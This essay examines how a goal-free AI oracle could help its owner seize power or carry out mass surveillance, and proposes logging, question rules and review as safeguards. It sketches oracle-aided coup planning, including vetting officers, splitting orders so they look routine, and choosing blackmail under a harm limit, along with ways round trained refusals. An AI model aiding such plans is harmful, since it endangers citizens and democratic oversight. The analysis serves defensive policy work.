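A very capable AI system could do great harm by pursuing its own goals or by helping its owner pursue theirs. An oracle with no goals avoids the first danger but not the second. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that the first group with a superintelligent oracle would have "immense power at their disposal". Bostrom made a similar point about the operator in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, people might misuse an oracle even if it worked as intended.

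Bengio, who proposed Scientist AI, acknowledged to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that its guarantee doesn't cover misuse by people. He also said that a small group using AI to build a dictatorship is probably even more likely than a loss of control over AI.

His reason was that he now sees a way to avoid losing control, so the ranking depends on Scientist AI working and on companies adopting it. Some people doubt that an oracle would remove even the danger of losing control, which leaves them with both dangers to worry about. The reading-group summary quotes an old objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that a system that only answers questions still needs goals to decide how to think.

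Removing the danger that an AI will act against its owner's wishes may increase the danger that the owner will misuse it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that would-be dictators can't carry out their plans with an AI that doesn't reliably do what they want. Methods that make AI more obedient therefore also make it more useful to them, although some methods could in principle avoid this. The paper assumes an AI that pursues goals, but much the same is true of an oracle. The owner of an honest oracle could act on its answers at once, without having to check each one for lies.

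### Questions an archive could not answer

William I's treasury officials could look up which manors a baron held, but no record could show whether he would rebel the next year, so the king had to ask his advisers.

An oracle could attempt to forecast events and to predict the effects of actions. A president might ask it whether the head of the army will resign this year, or what the other generals would do if the president dismissed him. By asking about the effects of every available option, the president could also get advice on strategy.

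Governments can already buy good forecasts from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) notes that hiring a team of them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A president also couldn't ask such a team which generals would support a coup without making its members suspicious. An oracle could answer that question about every officer in the army, and nobody else would need to know the president had asked.

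### How well AI forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The questions on ForecastBench are about real events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Some cover data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

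*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects that the comparison uses human predictions from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned to ask superforecasters again in the autumn.

A second comparison avoids this problem because people and AI systems answered the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a contest that the forecasting site Metaculus ran between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in summer 2026. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two equally good teams more than 90% of the time. But four of the professionals, scored individually, still beat every bot.

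In August 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later a bot was leading a Metaculus contest and bots held five of the top ten places, he reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these bots, but the rankings are public.

An AI that matched the best human forecasters would not by itself give its owner immense power. In a forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market prices supplied with the questions. So the owner of one of these systems would have learned little beyond the public price on subjects that people already bet on. But nobody runs a public market on whether a particular colonel would obey an order, and a government could give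 the model private records about the colonel.

### What would happen if

A strategist needs to know what an action would cause, which is harder than predicting what will happen. Suppose a president asks an oracle how likely the government is to lose the next election if the finance minister resigns. The oracle might correctly answer that defeat is more likely, because finance ministers tend to resign when the economy is already doing badly. The president can't conclude from this that forcing the minister out would lose votes. To find out, the president would need to compare what happens with and without the resignation, keeping everything else the same.

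Alexander suggests that an AI could approximate this by making separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether the country is at war, produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company already tries something like this, though Alexander found no studies of how well it works. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?"

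Such forecasts are difficult to score because history happens only once. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) therefore used simulated worlds in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They ran each simulation to a certain point, gave 24 language models a written report on it, and asked what would happen next. Then they replayed the simulation 1,000 times from that point to see how often each outcome occurred.

One of the simulations was Freeciv, a strategy game in which five civilizations trade, make alliances and fight. On most kinds of question about the game, no model did as well as a simple rule based only on what had happened in other games, though nine of the 24 models beat it on rare events. The researchers also gave the models one fact from later in the game and asked the same questions again. When the new fact mattered, the models usually changed their forecasts in the right direction, but often by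 the wrong amount. On average, their forecasts became no more accurate.

The models did better at predicting how a vaccination campaign would affect an epidemic. All 23 models in the comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Vaccines work in a well-understood way, while players in a strategy game respond to each other, as politicians do. So the poor results in Freeciv are probably a better guide to how well the models would give political advice. Those results may understate what the models can do, because Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings and without the searching and combining that Cassi's system uses. More capable models also tended to score better across the three simulations.

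In a third simulation, of a city, every model overestimated rare events. On average, the models gave probabilities between 5 and 30 per cent to events that occurred in 1.5 per cent of the replays. Some of this error was unavoidable, because the researchers had picked these events for being rare, and even a well-calibrated forecaster with limited information tends to guess too high on questions picked that way.

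Such errors could still matter to a ruler who fears a coup. If three of 200 officers (1.5 per cent) are plotting, but the oracle puts the chance at 5 per cent for each officer, the ruler would expect ten plotters and might arrest seven innocent people to reach that number.

Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and that it then solved one. An owner who relied on similar forecasts could be badly surprised by a rival's AI.

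### When only one side has the oracle

How much an owner gains from good advice also depends on whether rivals have it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) show this with a simple game in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. A treasure is hidden in one of two places, and two players each choose one to search. If both choose the right place, they split the treasure.

Without advice, each player gets half the treasure on average. If an oracle tells only one player where it is, that player always finds it and shares it only when the other guesses right, which happens half the time. The informed player therefore gets ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ on average, and the other gets ¼. If the oracle tells both players, each gets half, as they would without advice.

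Two governments with good oracles might both gain by avoiding a war that neither wants. But when one side's gain is the other's loss, as in a struggle over who will be president, the advantage of owning an oracle depends on the rival not having the same advice.

An oracle would have difficulty helping people defend themselves while refusing to help attackers, because both can ask the same question. Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a colleague unhappy, and it declined. When they said they were worried that a colleague might do this to them, it listed strategies to watch out for. A defence minister who asks which army units would be most likely to join a coup might want to prevent one or to organize one.

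If an oracle can't tell attackers from defenders and always gives defenders enough help to find their best strategy, it also gives equally capable attackers enough help to find theirs, however it words its advice. This has been proved for a large class of games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, once a player knows the defender's best strategy, working out the attacker's is comparatively easy. The proof doesn't cover an oracle that knows who is asking, and in some games an oracle can help the defender alone by revealing only part of what it knows.

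### People who can refuse

An oracle cannot arrest anyone, guard a building or fire a gun, however good its advice. Its owner still needs people to do these things, and they can refuse. In Leipzig in October 1989, the assembled police and soldiers held back. In France in 1942, the German police had lists and trains but needed French help to fill the trains. Even in Xinjiang, where a computer chose whom to investigate, officials had to find the people on its lists.

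People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how advanced AI could remove this restraint by doing the work of those others. A head of state might, for example, put AI systems loyal only to him into the army and the civil service. An oracle couldn't fill these roles, because it only answers questions. But the paper also raises the concern that a small group could have sole access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons, and an oracle could provide much of this help as written advice.

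A leader who only gets advice from an AI still needs other people to carry out a coup. Suppose it takes 200 people, any of whom could ruin it by refusing or warning somebody, and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of going along. The chance that all of them do is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. If obedient AI agents replaced all but 20 of them, the chance would rise to 67 per cent, even though the remaining people were no more loyal than before.

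An oracle can't replace soldiers, but it might help the leader choose them. If it could find 200 people who each had a 99.9 per cent chance of going along with the coup, there would be an 82 per cent chance that all of them would. The leader could also ask how to divide the plan into orders that each look routine, so that few people would see a reason to refuse.

An oracle probably could not predict loyalty this well. Soldiers, like East Germany's protesters, may not know what they will do until they see what others do. Telling a 98 per cent chance from a 99.9 per cent one also requires judging rare events well, which the models in the city simulation did not do. But even a roughly accurate oracle could help the leader by identifying the officers most likely to refuse.

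Human enforcers are an unreliable safeguard because they have to be willing to refuse orders, and many in the past were not. Dutch police took Jewish families from their homes, and few FBI agents refused to take part in the bureau's campaigns against lawful political groups.

An AI that acts might restrain its owner better than an oracle in one respect, if its developers trained it to refuse certain orders. The science writer Clay Farris Naff suggested this in a comment on the reading-group summary, giving the example of an order to commit genocide. An oracle can withhold an answer, but it has no part in what the owner does afterwards. The owner would prefer an AI that never refuses, which is the kind of loyalty Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about.

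### Turning answers into actions

The owner of an oracle can also turn it into something close to an agent. Bengio told Wiblin that you can ask an honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal while meeting a safety goal. Asking this about many actions and taking the best one gives you a policy, a rule for choosing what to do.

Write $Q(y \mid a, x)$ for the predictor's estimate of the probability that $y$ will happen if somebody takes action $a$ in situation $x$. The rule is then to choose

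$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; Q(\text{success} \mid a, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(\text{harm} \mid a, x) \le \varepsilon$$

The rule is to discard every action whose risk of harm is above the limit $\varepsilon$, then choose the remaining action most likely to succeed. Both estimates have to describe what the action would cause, and the example of the finance minister's resignation showed that this kind of question is difficult.

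Suppose a president wants parliament to extend his term and counts only deaths as harm. The oracle gives these invented estimates:

| Possible action | Chance that it works | Chance that somebody dies |
|---|---|---|
| Give a televised speech | 10% | 0.1% |
| Offer jobs to undecided members | 35% | 0.1% |
| Threaten to reveal members' secrets | 55% | 1% |
| Surround parliament with soldiers | 80% | 25% |

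With a limit of 2 per cent, the rule selects blackmail. If the president raises the limit to 30 per cent, it selects the soldiers. The oracle's answers have been honest throughout, and it has no goal of keeping the president in office. The outcome depends on what he counts as harm and how much of it he will accept. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that their system block actions "based on our risk tolerances", but a president who owns the system can set those tolerances himself.

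A short program could ask the oracle to suggest possible actions, ask about the effects of each, carry out the best one, add the result to the description of the situation, and start again. With ten options at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible plans. If every question cost one cent, checking them all would cost $1,000.

Bengio wants to build an agent out of the predictor because, as he told Wiblin, the world is demanding agents. He believes that similar mathematics and a modified way of training can give the agent the same kind of safety guarantee. An owner who just wrote the short program would have no such guarantee, and rare mistakes matter more when many plans are checked. Suppose half of the 100,000 plans are dangerous and the oracle wrongly rates one dangerous plan in a thousand as safe. About 50 dangerous plans would then pass the test. If drastic plans are also more likely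 to succeed, the program will tend to choose one of these 50, which would bring back the first danger, of an AI doing harm that nobody intended.

An owner might accept that risk to save time. According to the reading-group summary, an AI that waits for a person's approval may be too slow to compete with one that doesn't. A president who reads every answer before acting could lose to a rival whose program acts within seconds. Letting the AI act without approval takes only a few lines of code, so a promise to use a system only as an oracle would be easy to break.

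The program could carry out only some actions alone. It could send the blackmail messages itself, without involving a secretary who might object. But it would still have to order soldiers to surround parliament, and they could refuse.

Machines that can guard and shoot would remove this last obstacle. The owner could ask the oracle for blueprints, but would need factories, materials and workers to produce the machines in large numbers. The oracle might shorten the design work from years to weeks, but building the machines would take longer and be much harder to hide than asking for the designs.

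## Who may question the oracle, for what purpose and under whose review

The owner of an oracle may already have a list of names before a soldier or police officer has a chance to refuse an order. Rules about who may question the oracle, and what they may ask, could prevent the list from being made. Most such rules adapt restraints that governments have already tried on paper files and census returns.

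| Rule | Effect in a past case | How a government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the data the oracle may read | The 1929 census law kept the FBI away from census answers until 1942 | Change the law in an emergency, or buy similar data |
| Limit the questions officials may ask | Would have forbidden the 1964 FBI search on Barry Goldwater's staff | Call a political question a security question |
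| Send a log of questions to an independent body | Would have kept a record of that search beyond Hoover's reach | Use a tool that keeps no log, or replace the body's head |
| Train the model to refuse | Would have put an obstacle where FBI clerks put none | Retrain the model or switch to another |
| Let suppliers set terms of use | Could have slowed the count of Dutch Jews, for which officials rented a machine | Find another supplier |
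| Delete records | Would have left no names for the Census Bureau to release in 1943 | Stop deleting, or collect the data again |

### Data, suppliers, refusals and deletion

Limits on an oracle's data are fairly easy to check, because an inspector can see which databases it is connected to. But the information those limits exclude is often for sale. In 2015, Congress banned bulk collection of Americans' records under surveillance law, and the privacy group EPIC describes buying data from brokers as a way around the ban.

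Suppliers' terms have a similar gap. In May 2026, Patel recounts, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI, one of the eight, said its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance. But the Pentagon does not count purchased data as surveillance, so the ban may not cover the use that worries people most. Anthropic refused such terms, but the agreements left the Pentagon with plenty of other suppliers.

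A refusal trained into the model works even if no inspector is watching. However, anyone who holds the model's weights can train it away, and an official can get around it by splitting a forbidden question into several that look harmless. The model also has trouble telling attackers from defenders, as Mattsson and colleagues showed. A government's oracle could identify its users, though, because officials have to log in. It could answer a detective who has a court order and refuse one who doesn't, but it couldn't determine what either intended to do with the answer.

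A later government cannot recover records that have been deleted, as with census names. American agencies are supposed to delete most of what they incidentally intercept about Americans after five years, unless an official certifies that it has intelligence value. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, published by Just Security, Patel warns that a model could write these justifications far faster than any staff, so the official would only have to sign them. Agencies would also have to delete any summaries the model had made. They should keep the log of questions longer than the data, because deleting the log would destroy evidence of abuse, as Hoover's secretary did when she destroyed some of his papers.

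### From rules on databases to rules on questions

Purpose limitation, which West Germany's Constitutional Court required in 1983, is easiest to apply when each database serves one purpose. If the police ask for tax records, the tax office knows the police want them for something other than tax. An oracle that reads tax, health and travel records together has no single purpose, so the reason an official types in may be the only sign of why they want an answer.

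The reason someone types in for a search is weak evidence of its actual purpose. Section 702, a 2008 law, covers the collection of foreigners' communications. In 2024 Congress banned the FBI from searching messages collected under it purely for evidence of crimes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) explains that the ban had little effect, because agents can describe most searches as serving both law enforcement and foreign intelligence.

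Stricter rules can still greatly reduce the number of searches. After the FBI tightened its procedures in 2021, its searches for Americans fell from 3.4 million to about 204,000 in a year, according to a government report cited in *FBI Section 702 query violations*, on Kris Yotam's wiki.

But those rules apply when somebody types in an American's name, email address or other identifier. Patel points out that a language model searches by meaning. An analyst can ask who is organizing a protest without entering anyone's identifier, and the model can name a woman who never wrote the word "protest".

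A rule on questions could therefore depend on what the answer contains:

1. Officials may ask for totals about groups above a minimum size.
2. They need a court order for any answer that names people or describes a group small enough to find. The order must state the suspected crime and the evidence for it.
3. No order may select people by their political opinions, their religion or their attendance at a lawful event.

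The minimum size is needed because the US Army could use census tables of city blocks in 1942 without having any names. It isn't enough on its own. Suppose the minimum is 20 people. An official asks how many of a building's 21 residents attended a protest, and the answer is seven. The official asks again, leaving out one resident, and the answer is six. The official now knows that this resident attended, although both questions were allowed. To prevent this, the system would have to check each question against earlier ones or make its totals slightly inaccurate.

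### One request, from approval to review

Suppose an FBI official asks an oracle to list the people most likely to organize a Saturday protest against a new detention centre. The oracle reads intercepted messages, purchased phone location data and public posts, and returns 40 names.

The 2024 law requires FBI agents to record a reason for searching Section 702 data for an American and to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute. This official did not type anyone's name, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies. Under the rule on answers, the official would need a court order, and a judge should refuse to grant one because organizing a protest is legal.

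The official might then return with a tip that somebody plans to burn the centre down. The judge could allow a search for people who have discussed the plan, but not for everyone who has booked a bus or printed a leaflet. The rule is most likely to fail here, because a frightened judge may accept that any organizer could know about the plan.

*Logging.* The log should record the exact question, the model version, the data it read, any searches it ran by itself, the 40 names and everyone who received them. The definition of a search matters a great deal. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned that FBI agents were using a filter to pick people from a list of a foreign target's contacts and read their messages. The FBI had not treated these as searches, so it neither tracked nor counted them, according to a Just Security article on the FBI's statistics. The American Prospect (2026)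 reports that in March 2026 the surveillance court again objected to tools agencies had built for processing messages.

A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a compliance rate of 98.9 per cent for FBI searches for information about Americans. The rate covers only searches that the FBI identified as such and the Justice Department reviewed, so an improper search that was not identified or not reviewed cannot lower it. The department's inspector general did find, however, that rule changes had "significantly reduced" improper searches, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025).

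Software can make it much harder to remove an entry unnoticed than it was in Hoover's office. For each new entry $e_n$, the system computes a short code

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

from the entry and the previous code, and sends it to an outside body. $H$ is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that give the same code. If the FBI later changes or removes an entry, the codes it recomputes will no longer match the ones the outside body holds. That body can detect tampering without seeing the secret entries, although it cannot detect a search that never entered the log.

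The outside body must also be independent of whoever asks the questions. That became harder to arrange in the United States in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could no longer protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The log would be safer with a court or an office that answers to Congress than with a new executive agency.

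*Review.* Inspectors could put the same question to the saved version of the model and compare the names with the stated reason. If only three of the 40 people were connected to the fire, the inspectors could order the FBI to delete the other 37 names and tell those people what had happened.

Reviews of this kind can work. When American police search a national network of licence-plate cameras run by the company Flock Safety, the system prompts them for a reason or case number. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained the logs and found that more than 50 agencies had run searches related to protests, according to The Record's *Flock Safety cameras used to monitor protesters, rights group finds*. EFF reports that Delaware's state police ran nine searches connected with one animal-rights group in March 2025.

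The logs revealed the searches only after the police had made them. If officers visit the 40 people on Friday and this stops Saturday's protest, a review the next spring cannot undo that. It may deter the next such request, provided somebody loses a job over this one. Governments can also delay reviews. In April 2026 the FBI missed a court's deadline to process 28 pages about its own improper searches, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that had sued for them.

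### What the law required in late 2026

In the United States, no statute dealt specifically with asking a language model about intercepted or purchased data. Patel notes that the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026 that even a short stretch of location history can require a warrant. But that case, like *Carpenter*, did not concern purchased data. Resch reports in *Surveillance for Sale* that Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology compares buying such data to paying a landlord for a spare key instead of getting a search warrant.

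The executive branch's own rules also became vaguer. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's framework for AI in national security. The replacement requires such uses to respect civil liberties but doesn't specify how.

Section 702 expired that month, but existing court orders let agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. In November, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were trying to renew it before the new Congress took over. Guariglia (2026), in *EFF to Congress*, objected to plans to attach the renewal to a bill that Congress could hardly reject, such as one funding the government. Congress had removed census confidentiality in much the same way in 1942.

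The main reform proposal is the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which senators from both parties introduced on 12 March 2026. It would require a warrant to read Americans' messages in the Section 702 data, whatever the stated purpose, with exceptions for emergencies. Federal agencies would also need a warrant to buy Americans' data from brokers or to obtain their chatbot records. The bill was still pending in late 2026. A narrower bill on purchased data passed the House in 2024 but never became law.

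Even the reform bill might not settle the case of the 40 names. If a model reads everyone's messages and shows an analyst only a list, a court would have to decide whether the government had accessed each person's messages. The campaign group Restore the Fourth (2026) argues that AI makes the debate over warrants for individual searches look outdated. The warrant rule would still be useful if Congress made clear that reading by a machine counts as access.

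The European Union's AI Act goes further in regulating the police. It bans AI systems that predict whether somebody will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It also allows live facial recognition in public places only for a short list of purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack, and generally requires prior approval from a court or independent authority. It classes many other police uses as high-risk, which will require logs and human oversight, but a 2026 amendment postponed these requirements to December 2027.

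The AI Act's ban on predicting crime would probably not cover the request to identify protest organizers, because organizing a lawful protest is not a crime. The EU's law on police data is more relevant, since it lets the police process data revealing political opinions only where strictly necessary. Neither law applies when an intelligence agency uses a system exclusively for national security, but the AI Act does apply if the police start using the same system for ordinary policing.

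### Letting citizens question the state

Restricting who may use an oracle leaves the government with an advantage over everyone else. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes using AI to make the state easier to understand too. Caputo, a law professor, calls this scrutability and describes it as roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility. A state is scrutable when outsiders can understand what officials decided, why, and who was responsible.

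Caputo argues that governments need expertise to solve complicated problems, but that it makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to check. Overseers therefore check whether officials followed the right procedure, which produces more paperwork for everyone. American officials, for example, took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard. They had to process 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

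AI could make such records much easier to examine. A congressional aide could ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and how changing them would affect the result. Someone denied a disability benefit could learn what evidence was missing and how to appeal. Caputo would also require agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests and versions. Inspectors would need that record to repeat the question about the protest.

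Equal tools do not give people equal data, however. Even with a better tool for reading the FBI's summaries, the Justice Department could not have learned from them what the bureau had left out. Caputo also proposes that agencies run the chatbots that explain their decisions to the public, and acknowledges that the agencies could use them for propaganda. Independent reviewers could test the chatbots' answers for bias, but they too would need access to the original records.

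Giving people equal data would not give them equal power to act on it. A citizen who discovers an illegal search cannot arrest the official responsible, and Caputo concedes that AI cannot make legislators oversee an agency if they don't want to. The Church Committee could act on what it found because it had subpoena power and the Senate was willing to use it.

Wide access would also help stalkers and abusive former partners. Even officials with authorized access have stalked people. A police officer in Joplin, Missouri, lost his job for using the licence-plate network to do so. In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, van Pelt defends publishing the network's search logs unredacted and says published logs led to criminal charges against another officer, in Milwaukee. EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union want laws restricting the release of such records. Both sides have a point, because a log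 that shows whom the police searched for can reveal an officer's misconduct but also identify the victim.

A government could avoid much of this conflict by treating questions about officials differently from questions about private people. Anyone could ask how an agency reached a decision, which rules it applied and how often it searched for protesters. Asking where a particular woman sleeps would require a court order, but she could ask what records the government holds on her and who has looked at them. The law that opened the Stasi files made a similar distinction, though it took a revolution to get the files away from the people who had kept them.
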